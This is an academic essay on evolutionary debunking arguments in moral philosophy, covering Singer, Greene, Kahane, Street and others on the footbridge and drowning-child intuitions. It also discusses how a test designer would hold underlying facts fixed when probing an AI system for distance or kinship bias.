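In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) traces much of everyday morality to natural selection. Animals that favoured their offspring left more descendants with the same tendency. Monkeys that groomed each other and shunned those who never returned the favour did better than monkeys that groomed indiscriminately, and Singer thinks ideas of fairness and punishment could have grown out of such practices. He explains the aversion to violence at close quarters in a similar way. For most of the past, people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only by hitting, pushing, strangling or clubbing with a stick or stone.

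In Kahane's terms, the causal premise is that evolution explains the intuition against pushing, and the epistemic premise is that evolution does not track moral truth. Singer's words suggest a narrower epistemic premise, that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. This is a moral judgment about one kind of feature, so it does not discredit intuitions about other features. But anyone who accepts it will probably also accept that personal force is irrelevant, and then she only needs to know that personal force affects people's verdicts, not why it does. Kahane's broader premise makes the evolutionary history essential, but it applies equally to any other intuition that evolution explains.

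Greene's argument about punishment in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* relies more on evolutionary history. He argues against retribution, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if their suffering does no good. He cites a study by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov in which people considered fining a vaccine company after a child had died. In one version the fine would lead the company to make a safer vaccine, and in the other it would lead the company to stop making a vaccine that did more good than harm. Most respondents said the fine should be the same in both.

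Greene holds that people evolved a desire to punish cheats because it helped our ancestors to cooperate. Natural selection gave people a direct desire to punish, rather than a desire for the benefits of cooperation and the ability to see when punishment would secure them, just as it made them hungry rather than interested in nutrition. As a result, people want to punish even when punishment is useless. Greene argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if this by-product of a crude mechanism matched an independent truth about what wrongdoers deserve. He doesn't say that evolutionary by-products are bad in themselves, and gives love for adopted children as an example of a good one.

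### Distance and the duty to rescue

In 1972 Singer asked his readers to imagine a small child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone passing by ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer explained this by the general principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. It follows that people should spend money on saving children abroad rather than on luxuries. Most people disagree, feeling that they must save the nearby child but may decline to help the distant one.

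Greene offers an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors could come across a drowning child, but they never had the chance to save anonymous strangers through modest material sacrifices. The nearby child therefore triggers a strong feeling of obligation, and the distant child doesn't. As a debunking argument, this becomes:

1. People believe they owe less to distant children because, for evolutionary reasons, only nearby children trigger the feeling of obligation.
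2. Whether our ancestors could have helped such a child has no bearing on what we owe that child now.
3. So people aren't justified in believing they owe distant children less, unless they have some other reason.

Defending the causal premise requires ruling out several rival explanations. People may feel less obliged to donate than to save a drowning child because they think they owe less to foreigners, that others should help, or that aid doesn't work. Greene answers that it would be wrong for a tourist to let a foreign child drown, that idle onlookers don't excuse anyone from helping, and that if some aid is wasteful, we should look for better aid. These answers show that none of the differences would cancel the duty by itself, but people could be responding to several of them at once, or to others. For example, saving the child takes a few minutes, whereas a charity can ask for more money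 every month.

The child in the pond is also a particular child, while a donor rarely knows whom her money will save. Greene describes an experiment by Small and Loewenstein in which subjects received $10 each and some then lost it by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could give part of it to one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. The number told them nothing about the person, yet those who already had it gave 60% more on average. Greene counts this as part of the same effect, since a person who is close by is always a particular person. But an apparent discount for distance may then partly be a preference for identified victims, and some experiments that separate distance from the factors that usually accompany it suggest that distance itself has no effect.

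People might also have good reasons for the distinction. Kamm and the philosopher Colin McGinn have defended theories on which we must help the nearby child but have no comparable duty to distant ones. Greene finds it suspicious that such theories match our feelings so well. But someone may begin with a feeling and later find good reasons for it, and Kahane points out that a debunker has to rule this out too.

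If Greene can rule all of this out, he has mainly explained why a feeling is absent. A metal detector's silence is no evidence that a bag contains no plastic explosive, because the detector would be silent either way. Similarly, if people would feel little obligation to distant children whether or not they had one, the lack of feeling is not evidence for or against an obligation.

Kahane thinks the argument leaves two ways to be consistent. We could extend our concern to distant children, or stop caring about the nearby ones. Greene finds it uncomfortable to say that an accident of evolution made him insensitive to people far away and that he is still perfectly justified in ignoring them. Kahane imagines an egoist saying that an accident of evolution made him sensitive to other people's suffering and that he is still perfectly justified in making sacrifices for them, which should be equally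 uncomfortable. To reach Singer's conclusion, we have to keep the belief that we ought to save the child in the pond, although evolution explains that belief at least as well as it explains our indifference to distant children.

### The argument against every moral belief

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, addresses realists, who believe that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, independently of all our attitudes. She starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they should return favours and have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers. The opposite beliefs are conceivable, but hardly anyone holds them. Chimpanzees, too, seem moved to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

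Street thinks that people inherit basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a response, rather than moral opinions. Culture and reflection then build on these tendencies. She expects that our considered morality would be very different if we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own.

Moral realists have to explain how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might land there, but only by luck. Reflection doesn't solve this problem, because people test a moral belief against their other moral beliefs, which natural selection has also shaped.

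Street thinks it is bad science to suppose instead that natural selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths, because there is a simpler explanation. The feeling that one ought to return a favour works much like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It links a situation to a useful response, whether or not favours really ought to be returned. Artiga (2015) replies in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. If so, the case against pushing needs a new epistemic premise as well. Kahane, however, doubts that anyone can give a plausible account of how evolution tracked independent values.

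Joyce reaches a similar result by asking what we must assume to explain the moral sense. We can't explain why our ancestors saw predators without assuming that there were predators. But according to Joyce, researchers can explain how the moral sense evolved without assuming that anything was actually right or wrong. Charles Darwin had already remarked that if people had evolved more like bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

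Kahane shows that the global argument has the same structure as the selective one:

1. *Causal premise.* Our evolutionary history explains why we have the evaluative beliefs we have.
2. *Epistemic premise.* Evolution does not track evaluative truth.
3. *Metaethical assumption.* Evaluative truths are independent of our attitudes.
4. *Conclusion.* None of our evaluative beliefs is justified.

Joyce accepts the skeptical conclusion for morality, though he thinks we might keep moral language as a useful fiction. Street finds that conclusion so implausible that she instead rejects the assumption that values are independent of our attitudes.

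Kahane argues that the selective argument also needs the assumption that values don't come from our own attitudes, though people usually don't notice that Singer and Greene rely on it. If values do come from our attitudes, there is no separate truth that evolution could have led us away from. Someone who holds this view might still give up her feeling about pushing, but her reason would be that it conflicts with other things she cares about, not where the feeling came from.

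### Can the argument stop at pushing?

If evolution doesn't track moral truth, this counts against every intuition that evolution produced. Several philosophers, including Berker and Kahane, have warned that consequentialist intuitions are vulnerable too. The clearest case is the belief that pain is bad, which few forms of utilitarianism could do without. As Street observes, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. This explanation is far less speculative than the one about pushing, so if an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief, the belief that pain is bad should be among the first discredited.

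Singer recognized part of the problem in 2005, when he conceded that someone who approves of pushing in the footbridge case may also be relying on an intuition, that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. But he doubted that this intuition comes from evolution, because natural selection does not favor animals that care about others merely as members of their species. He suggested that it is a rational intuition, more like an axiom than a gut reaction.

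de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, developed this reply. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick had found two principles equally compelling: that each person should pursue her own good, and that everyone's good matters equally. de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families but can't explain why anyone would accept complete impartiality. Reasoning in general helps animals to survive, and a creature that can reason may go on to grasp truths that are no use to its genes. So the impartial principle escapes the debunking argument, and partiality doesn't.

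Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer their evolutionary claims but argues that these don't support the conclusion they want. Under the impartial principle, everyone's good has equal weight, but the principle doesn't specify what is good for anyone. If the argument discredits our beliefs about pain and happiness, the principle is empty. De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond that if no theory of well-being is immune, we can return to whatever other reasons we had for preferring one. Kahane compares this with members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great, then learn that they all believe he is great because they were brainwashed. They shouldn't return to their disagreement, because they have lost their reason to think he is great.

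Impartiality may also be less independent of evolution than it seems. Kahane imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone points out that his yard isn't special, so if he counts any grass he should count all of it. The criticism is fair, but if counting grass is pointless, so is counting all the grass in the world. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for family and friends, using reason to extend that concern to everyone doesn't make it credible again.

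Non-consequentialists can appeal to reason too. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that evolution would probably favour some mixture of concern for oneself and one's relatives, so it explains pure egoism no better than pure impartiality. Sidgwick claims that it is certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children, and Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. If a consequentialist may say that the belief that pain is bad survives careful thought even though evolution predisposed us to hold it, a parent may say the same about her belief that she has a duty to her child.

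One possible response is that we know pain is bad by direct experience, which no evolutionary explanation can challenge. Kahane replies that knowing what pain feels like isn't the same as knowing that it is bad in the realist's sense. He also notes that direct experience would be a separate source of moral knowledge from the general power of reasoning that de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on.

Kahane's objection seems decisive against the claim that evolution by itself singles out utilitarianism among moral theories. But evolutionary history may still count against some intuitions more than others. Kahane allows that if evolution influenced our beliefs to different degrees, and we could roughly measure those degrees, we should lower our confidence in each belief in proportion. He expects the losses to be large and to include some of our most basic beliefs. But a belief that fits with much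 else we believe has more support than a bare reaction to pushing someone.

### Two explanations of one belief

A biologist can explain a robin's spring song by the lengthening days, which change its hormones, or by the mates and territory that singing won for earlier robins. Both explanations are correct. The first describes what happens inside the bird now, and the second explains why birds with that mechanism spread.

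Andreas Mogensen, whose thesis is *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, argues against debunkers by distinguishing an intuition's distant evolutionary causes from its nearer psychological ones. An evolutionary account explains why the tendency to have an intuition spread, but not what goes on in someone's mind when she condemns an act. She may condemn cruelty because she understands what it does to the victim, even if natural selection is why her species can care about such things. The article *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* also draws this distinction.

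William FitzPatrick raises the related objection that evolution gave people general abilities to reason and to learn from each other, which they may have used to discover moral truths, such as that slavery is wrong. A debunker who insists that evolution explains such beliefs without any help from good reasons is assuming what they were supposed to prove. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2017) argues that the debunkers' central claim, that evolution explains our moral beliefs, is ambiguous. On one reading it is plausibly true but has no bearing on whether the beliefs are justified, and on the other it would have a bearing but is false.

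Debunkers can answer that the two explanations aren't always so independent. Evolution probably favoured people who could count, but counting was useful because it gave the right answers, since someone who thought that three lions minus two left none would be in danger. On Street's account, a moral feeling would have been just as useful if it were false. That gives a debunker some reason to doubt that our present psychological processes track moral truth. It doesn't show what those processes are, so the selective argument also needs psychological evidence about the present. For pushing, the experiments on personal force provide some of that evidence.

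### Using moral beliefs to judge evolution

David Enoch explains how evolution could have led us towards the moral truth. His argument, which philosophers call a third-factor reply, assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed people to value what helped them to survive, so if survival is good, many of the things they came to value will be good too. Their beliefs match the truth because both are connected to a third factor, survival, even though neither caused the other. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, offers a similar defence with two cases. If pain really is bad, we can explain why evolution led us to a true belief about it. If it isn't, our values are badly mistaken, but they would have been mistaken whatever evolution had done.

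Enoch can be criticized for assuming a moral claim in order to defend moral claims. Defenders answer that we can't show that our eyesight or arithmetic is reliable without trusting some of what we see or calculate. Kahane doesn't settle whether this answer works, but he points out that anyone can use it. Someone who assumes that parents owe more to their own children can just as easily explain why evolution led people to believe this correctly.

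Katia Vavova argues that we can't conclude that evolution probably misled us without some idea of what the moral truth is. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we have no such idea. For all we would know, morality might consist in caring for relatives and returning favours, and evolution would have led us to it. If we keep some moral beliefs for comparison, we will find that many of the tendencies evolution favoured agree with them. Either way, the global argument doesn't give us a good reason to think that we are mistaken about morality in general.

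Street could reply that the burden is on the realist, and that we shouldn't trust our moral beliefs without a positive reason to think they are reliable. But if that reason must presuppose nothing about morality, the demand is as hard to meet as a demand to show that perception is reliable without relying on perception. Most of us don't become sceptics about perception because we can't meet that demand.

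Vavova's point is much less damaging to a selective argument. Someone who doubts one intuition can keep her other moral beliefs and use them as a standard. Suppose she thinks a killing is bad because of what the victim loses and what the killer intends. By that standard, an aversion that distinguishes between pushing someone with a pole and dropping him through a trapdoor responds to the wrong thing. A deontologist could say that bodily force really is worse and add a third-factor explanation of why we evolved to notice it. But she would first need some reason to believe that bodily force is worse, and few people defend that claim when they consider it in the abstract.

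This rescue makes the selective argument depend on a judgment that the feature doesn't matter, which is the premise that Berker said came from the armchair. The evolutionary story supports the argument in a smaller way, by explaining why so many people would have the intuition even if it were wrong.

### Is the intuition an adaptation at all?

The causal premise is often the weakest part of a debunking argument. Street warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation (a trait that spread because it helped its bearers reproduce). She calls her own evolutionary claims speculative, though she thinks the outline is secure enough. Greene simply assumes that the evolutionary theories are broadly correct.

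Kahane doubts that the debunker needs to show that a trait is an adaptation. Some traits spread by genetic drift (chance changes in a population's genes), which would be even less likely than selection to lead us to moral truth. Kahane thinks it is enough that a strong disposition towards the belief is innate. That is still an empirical claim, and it is in doubt for the aversion to pushing, which Greene now thinks comes mainly from learning.

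People usually cite agreement across cultures as evidence that an aversion is innate. In the 45-country replication, personal force lowered approval in all three groups of countries. An innate aversion would explain this, but so would a learned one, because children everywhere learn that shoving someone off a height hurts him. People's reluctance to fire a fake gun also suggests that learning can produce similar feelings, because guns are too recent for us to have evolved an aversion to them.

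Better evidence would be a reaction that appears in young children before they could have learned it, that appears in closely related species, or that varies between people partly because of their genes. Street admits that differences in full moral judgments probably have little to do with genes. She claims only that, for much of our evolutionary history, genes helped explain differences in the simpler tendencies behind those judgments. This is difficult to test because researchers can't run twin studies on past populations.

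Without such evidence, it is easy to find an evolutionary explanation for the beliefs one already rejects. Kahane observes that people's opinions about which moral views are vulnerable tend to match their prior commitments. He warns against both "just so" stories about how a belief evolved and "just not so" stories, which are confident claims that no evolutionary explanation is possible. Singer's claim about the intuition that five deaths are worse than one may be a "just not so" story. A preference for saving more members of one's own group could well have been useful, and people might then have extended it to everyone.

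### Singling out one feature

A test designer might want to list kinship as irrelevant to whom an AI system should tell a rescuer to save. She can cite a credible evolutionary explanation of why parents favour their own children, and studies may show that kinship changes people's verdicts even when everything else in the case stays the same. But parents can also give reasons for favouring their children: they brought the child into the world, the child depends on them, and love between particular people is part of a good life. To use the evolutionary explanation against the intuition, she has to show that these reasons don't support it or are only rationalisations. She also has to base her judgement that kinship doesn't matter on moral beliefs that evolution doesn't discredit just as much. For example, if her only objection to partiality is that it evolved, she can't rely on the belief that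 suffering is bad, which also has an evolutionary explanation.

The intuition that personal force matters morally is easier to debunk, mainly because so few people defend it. If the designer can show that people react to the force itself, and would do so even if it made no moral difference, she has a fair case for discounting the reaction. It doesn't matter much whether the reaction is innate or learned. She still has to argue separately that pushing someone and dropping him through a trapdoor are morally alike.

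An evolutionary explanation can also weaken the evidence from a survey of intuitions. Derek Parfit thought that such an explanation is neutral about whether an attitude is justified, except that we can no longer support the attitude by pointing out that we all share it. If we would all have it whether or not it was justified, our agreement is no evidence for it. Kahane thinks this understates the damage, because the explanation can also undercut each person's own intuition. Even on Parfit's cautious view, 10,000 respondents who share an inherited reaction do not provide 10,000 independent pieces of evidence.

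## Can an apparently arbitrary cue stand in for something that matters?

People pour away milk that smells sour. The smell is harmless, but the bacteria that usually come with it could make them ill. A debunker could correctly point out that people react to the smell and that the smell itself doesn't matter, but drinking the milk would still be foolish.

Defenders of the intuition against pushing can say something similar about personal force. They can grant Greene that force changes people's verdicts and that it doesn't matter morally in itself, but deny that this makes the verdicts unreliable, because in ordinary life force usually goes along with something that does matter. On this view personal force is a cue, a feature people react to because it is a sign of another feature. This is probably the best defence of the intuition, since hardly anyone wants to argue that personal force matters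 in itself. But its defenders have to say what force is a sign of.

### What a push might be a sign of

Force might be a sign that Joe is using the man. Deontologists such as Kamm think it can matter a great deal how a victim's death is connected with saving the others, and shoving someone to where his body will be useful is one of the clearest cases of using him. But Joe uses the man just as much in the trapdoor and loop cases, and many more people approve of what he does there.

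A defender could reply that force makes people notice that the man is being used. This fits the finding that people hardly mind when Joe knocks a man off the bridge by accident, since Joe isn't using him. If so, the people who approve of the trapdoor are the ones who have missed something. But readers of the trapdoor story are also told that the man's body will stop the trolley, so force would draw their attention to the use without giving them new information.

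Personal force might instead be a sign that a plan is less likely to work. In real life, pushing a heavy man off a bridge would very likely kill him and quite possibly save nobody, while a railway switch reliably diverts trains. It makes sense to dislike a plan that combines near-certain harm with a doubtful rescue. This can't be the whole explanation, because personal force still made a difference when Greene and colleagues controlled for people's doubts about whether the plan would work.

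A push also breaks a valuable rule. Most societies forbid assault, and people can stand next to strangers on railway bridges partly because nearly everyone follows that rule without weighing the benefits of breaking it. Few people have ever needed a similar rule about trapdoors. Freiman's *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* (2015) uses this idea to defend the intuition. The remaining possibility is that a push is evidence about the person who does it.

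### Judging the person instead of the act

In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue that people who seem to be judging an act are often judging whether the person who did it is good or bad. Acts then matter as evidence of character, and a fairly harmless act can be strong evidence. In one study they describe, participants were willing to pay one executive candidate an extra $1 million in salary to avoid hiring a rival who had asked for a $40,000 marble table.

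People's judgments of an act can differ from their judgments of the person who does it. Participants thought it worse for a man to beat up his girlfriend than to beat up her cat, but they thought the man who beat the cat was more cold-hearted and sadistic. In another study, participants felt that throwing an injured man off a sinking lifeboat was the morally correct way to save the other passengers, yet they suspected that passengers who did this were selfish and lacking in moral character. In a third case, participants praised a hospital administrator's decision to buy equipment that would save many future patients instead of paying for one little boy's operation, but they thought less of his character because he seemed to lack empathy. Landy and Uhlmann (2018), in *Morality is Personal*, report that results of this kind are highly replicable.

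Uhlmann and colleagues use this idea to reinterpret several supposed biases. For example, people blame a tennis player more for ordering his rival a dish that contains an allergen than for failing to warn him about one. They may reason that it takes a worse person to do harm than to let it happen. The same reasoning extends easily to the footbridge case. Someone who can shove a stranger to his death must be able to override a great deal of ordinary feeling, which someone who can flip a switch might not be able to do. The link between psychopathic traits and approval of pushing suggests there is some basis for suspecting people who would push.

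However, the defender must show more specifically that willingness to push a man with a pole reveals a worse character than willingness to open a trapdoor under him. She also has to explain why character should affect our judgment of the act. Participants in the lifeboat study judged the two separately, so respondents who read about Joe could presumably have approved of his act while disliking him for it. But Greene and colleagues asked only about the act, so perhaps respondents had no way to express the dislike. There is some evidence that one judgment can affect the other. When participants first thought about the character of a man who had defaced a picture of Martin Luther King Jr., they judged the act more harshly.

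Researchers could check this by asking about both the act and the agent in the pole and trapdoor versions. If force is mainly a cue to character, people's answers about Joe should differ more between the versions than their answers about what he did. Force would then be relevant to how much we should trust or blame Joe, but that wouldn't show that pushing is a worse way to save five people.

### The hold-fixed test

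Researchers can test all these defences in the same way. They state the underlying feature in the story, keep it the same in every version, vary only the cue, and see whether people's verdicts still change. If people react to the cue because it is evidence of the underlying feature, it should lose most of its influence once they already know about that feature. Researchers should also vary the feature while holding the cue fixed, to check that people care about the feature at all.

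The table below uses invented numbers to show how this might work for two cues. The underlying feature is the chance that the plan will succeed. The first pair of ratings is for the strength of the duty to save a child, and the second is for how acceptable it is to kill one man to save five. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

| What the story says about the chance of success | Child nearby | Child far away | Gap | Trapdoor | Push | Gap |
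|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| The plan is certain to work | 84 | 82 | 2 | 64 | 46 | 18 |
| The plan has an even chance | 55 | 54 | 1 | 40 | 24 | 16 |

When the story leaves out the chance of success, distance and pushing both change the verdicts a lot. When it states the chance, the effect of distance nearly vanishes, but the effect of pushing falls only from 25 points to 18 or 16. Ratings are much lower in the bottom row than in the row above, so people do care about the chance of success. In this imaginary study, distance affects verdicts almost entirely because people take it as a sign that help may not work, while about two-thirds of the effect of pushing has some other source.

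That source could be a brute reaction to force, or it could be another underlying feature that the story doesn't mention, such as Joe's character. The researchers would have to state that feature too and run the study again. The test can therefore rule out explanations one at a time but can never show that it has ruled out all of them.

Readers may also not fully accept what a story tells them. If a chemist adds a sour smell to fresh milk in front of you, you will probably still hesitate to drink it. A remaining gap in people's judgments could therefore mean that they care about the cue itself, or that their feelings haven't adjusted to the facts. In either case the reaction is no longer informative, but only in the first would they stand by it after thinking about it.

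A cue can be objectionable even if it stops having an effect once people know about the underlying feature. Suppose a landlord turns away callers who speak a certain dialect but accepts them once he has seen their bank statements. He is then using dialect as a sign of whether they can pay the rent, which is relevant to a landlord. We would still object, because the sign may be a poor one and because it is unfair to make these callers prove what other callers don't have to. So a defender of the cue has to show that the underlying feature matters, that the cue goes along with it, and that relying on the cue is fair to the people it affects. The first two are difficult to show for personal force, and the third is also a serious problem for dialect.

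### What distance stands for

Researchers have done this most carefully for distance. When a child is drowning in front of us, we can see what is happening, we know we can reach her, and she probably belongs to our community. A child in danger far away usually differs in all these ways, so we can't learn from an ordinary comparison of the two whether people care about distance itself.

The 2013 study by Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann that Butterfill cites separated distance from how directly the agent learns of the need, whether the agent and the victim belong to the same group, and how effective the help would be. When these were the same for the near and the distant victim, distance made no difference to how strong people thought the obligation to help was.

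In another experiment, Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, looked at where the agent's means of helping are. For example, someone might be far from a drowning swimmer but own a boat moored beside the swimmer. In some conditions, people felt more obliged to help if the means were close to the victim. This makes sense if people mainly care about whether they can help effectively, because a boat near the swimmer is more useful than a nearby owner without the boat.

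These results change what Singer has to argue. If people feel they owe less to a child abroad because they doubt their money will reach her, or because she isn't part of their community, telling them that distance itself doesn't matter won't change their minds, because they already agree. He has to convince them that the money will reach her, or that sharing a community with a child shouldn't matter.

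The evidence so far gives less support to the idea that personal force stands in for something that matters, since its effect on people's judgments remained when Greene controlled for doubts about whether the plan would work. But that control was weaker than telling participants the odds and varying them. A defender of the intuition can also still argue that personal force may stand in for the agent's character or for a violation of the rule against violence.

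### A rule of thumb that misfires

Suppose people react to force because it usually signals something important, and they still react to it in stories where that important thing is absent. One natural conclusion is that the intuition is a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually gives a good answer but sometimes a bad one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013), in *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, compares deontology with the mental shortcuts that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky discovered. In one of their studies, people estimated how many words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", or how many have "n" as the second-to-last letter. Most people give a higher number for "ing", although every word that ends in "ing" also has "n" in that position. They judge by how easily examples come to mind, which is usually a decent guide to how common something is.

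An intuition can persist even after we know it is mistaken. Sunstein recalls a question about Linda, a former philosophy student with strong views on social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, since all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew this, but said that a little man in his head kept jumping up and down and shouting that she can't just be a bank teller. People who accept that the push will save five lives and still feel that it's wrong may be in Gould's position.

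Sunstein suggests that deontology as a whole could be a heuristic of this kind. On this view, consequences are what really matter, and deontological intuitions usually produce good ones, for example by protecting free speech, but sometimes go badly wrong. He stops short of endorsing this. As Berker pointed out, ethics has no agreed answers against which to check a shortcut. Sunstein says that settling whether only consequences matter requires "not a psychology of moral argument, but a moral argument". According to Sunstein, Kamm (2009) reaches much the same conclusion in *Neuroscience and Moral Reasoning*.

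Calling an intuition a heuristic leaves open what it is a heuristic for. According to *Resource-rational contractualism*, moral heuristics are efficient shortcuts to what people would agree on if they had time to negotiate. A rule against shoving people off bridges could be a shortcut to saving the most lives or to such an agreement. If it approximates an agreement, showing that it sometimes leads to more deaths doesn't prove that it has failed, because people might have agreed to it knowing that.

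### Can the feeling learn?

The heuristic view suggests that a moral intuition is a fixed reaction, triggered whenever the cue is present. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, rejects that picture. He says a growing body of neuroscience research suggests that the brain's emotional system is a flexible learning system, although psychologists have traced moral intuitions to automatic "button-pushing" responses. An experienced driver may pick up on signs she couldn't list and slow down before a junction without knowing why. A person's moral intuition might likewise sum up a lot of experience with violence, including much that they can't put into words.

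Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, describe the debate as one between Singer, who treats intuitions as a store of misinformation and bias, and Kamm, who treats agreement with intuition as nearly a necessary condition for accepting a theory. In a 2007 paper that Freiman quotes, Allman and Woodward argue that people often detect others' mental states by simulating them through their own emotions. If so, someone who recoils from pushing the man may be responding to what he would feel as he fell, which is morally relevant. This doesn't obviously explain the trapdoor case, since a man who falls through a trapdoor is presumably just as frightened.

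*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that moral intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning but argues that philosophers can't rely on them without giving reasons to think they are trustworthy. This seems right. The driver's hunch deserves some trust because she has driven through many junctions and found out each time whether there was a car, but nobody has had that kind of practice with shoving someone to save five lives.

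A separate question is whether intuitions can weigh more than one consideration at a time. Greene has described the aversion to harming someone as an alarm that makes an absolute demand, which people can't weigh against other values. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested this with a dilemma that allows compromises. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A bombs civilians, B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A drops no bombs, and killing 4 million civilians will save nearly all of them. The researchers asked 1,745 participants what they *felt* was right, and let them choose either extreme or something in between. Participants answered 21 versions with different numbers, then the same 21 with a change in who had supported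 or volunteered for the war.

Seventy-one percent of the participants at least once chose a compromise between killing no civilians and killing as many as it took, and most of them did so several times. If the alarm were absolute, people would always choose one of the two extremes.

Guzmán and colleagues also checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. To see what an inconsistency looks like, consider two of their versions:

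- Killing 3 million civilians saves all 6 million soldiers, and killing 2 million saves 4 million. A participant kills all 3 million.
- Killing 2 million civilians saves all 7 million soldiers, and killing 1 million saves 3 million. The same participant kills 1 million.

She gave up a million civilians to save 2 million more soldiers in the first version, but refused to do so to save 4 million more soldiers in the second. No single ranking of outcomes fits both choices, as long as saving more people is better. Simulated participants who chose at random made a median of 61 inconsistencies of this general type. When neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war, 71% of the real participants made none. Even among those who had compromised, 59% made none.

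The answers also changed sensibly with the facts. The researchers estimated how much weight the average participant gave to civilians' lives, on a scale where 0.5 means that civilians' and soldiers' lives count equally. The weight was 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported it.

Greene replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that this misses their main point, that his theory can't explain why the compromises are so consistent. They seem to be right that an absolute alarm can't produce this pattern, though a version of Greene's theory in which feelings have weights might.

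The result gives limited support to the defence of cues. It shows that quick moral judgments can weigh several considerations in an orderly way, but not that the weights are correct. A participant who gave civilians' lives no weight, or gave less weight to the lives of people of a certain race, would still pass the consistency check perfectly. The study also gave participants every relevant fact, whereas in real life, as *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* observes, we aren't given explicit death tolls to trade off. Cues matter most when facts are missing, and the war dilemma didn't test how people use cues.

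### Keeping an intuition that may be false

Freiman grants Greene and Singer, for the sake of argument, that consequentialism is the correct moral standard and that deontological intuitions are poor guides to it, but argues that consequentialists should still want people to keep trusting some of these intuitions in their personal conduct.

His main example is a taxi passenger who runs off without paying. Chasing him or going to the police will probably cost the driver more than the fare. One driver's decision to let it go won't change what passengers generally expect, so a driver who wants to do the most good should forget about it, work an extra hour and give the money to charity. But if every driver reasons like this, passengers learn that they can ride for free, and everyone ends up worse off.

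Drivers gain little by adopting a rule of punishing cheats *because* the rule is useful. Once the passenger has run off, the threat has failed to deter him, and breaking the rule is now more useful than following it. Freiman illustrates this with Greene's story about two partners in crime, Art and Bud. Art builds a robot that will punish Bud if he confesses, and the threat works because nobody can stop the robot. Freiman says that treating moral feelings as rules of thumb is like adding an override button to the robot. Bud would know that Art had no reason to go through with the punishment after a confession, so the threat would be empty. Drivers therefore have to believe that cheats really deserve punishment.

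Freiman thinks the norm against pushing works the same way. It lets people use bridges and trolleys without fear of each other, and one anonymous exception would hardly reduce that trust. People who calculated case by case would therefore push whenever doing so would save more lives, and the trust would eventually collapse. It survives because people's aversion to pushing stops them from doing it.

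Another advantage of the aversion is that nearly everyone already has it. Freiman compares this with language. Suppose two people each get a benefit of 8 if they both speak English, 10 if they both speak Esperanto, and nothing if they speak different languages. Esperanto is better, but if both speak English, neither gains by switching alone. An inherited set of moral feelings could be worth keeping for the same reason, even if utilitarians would have designed a better one. Freiman would leave large questions of policy, where people's intuitions conflict, to utilitarian reasoning.

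This is a good argument for having the intuition, but it gives no reason to think the intuition is true. A critic of consequentialism can't cite the footbridge intuition as evidence and then defend it by saying that it has good consequences. The argument also supports a broader norm than the intuition does. People would be just as afraid to stand on bridges if strangers were willing to open trapdoors under them, so the useful norm would forbid both pushing people and dropping them through trapdoors, while the aversion to force mainly protects us from being pushed.

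The argument also relies on one person's choice having almost no effect on what others expect. That isn't true of an AI system that advises millions of people. Its makers can't assume that an exception would go unnoticed, so they could defend a firm rule against pushing on consequentialist grounds without relying on a mistaken belief.

### What a written case has to state

Suppose a designer wants to test whether an AI system is biased by distance, and writes this pair:

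- A child is drowning ten metres from Anna. How strong is Anna's obligation to help?
- A child is drowning five thousand kilometres from Anna. How strong is Anna's obligation to help?

An invariance test would require the same rating for both cases, but a sensible judge would rate them differently, since Anna can probably reach the first child and can't reach the second. Neither case specifies whether she can help, and distance is excellent evidence about that. To make the test fair, the designer has to state the underlying facts, for example that in both cases Anna is the only person who knows, and that she can press a button that will certainly bring a rescuer in time. Distance is then no longer evidence about whether help will work, so any remaining difference in ratings needs another justification.

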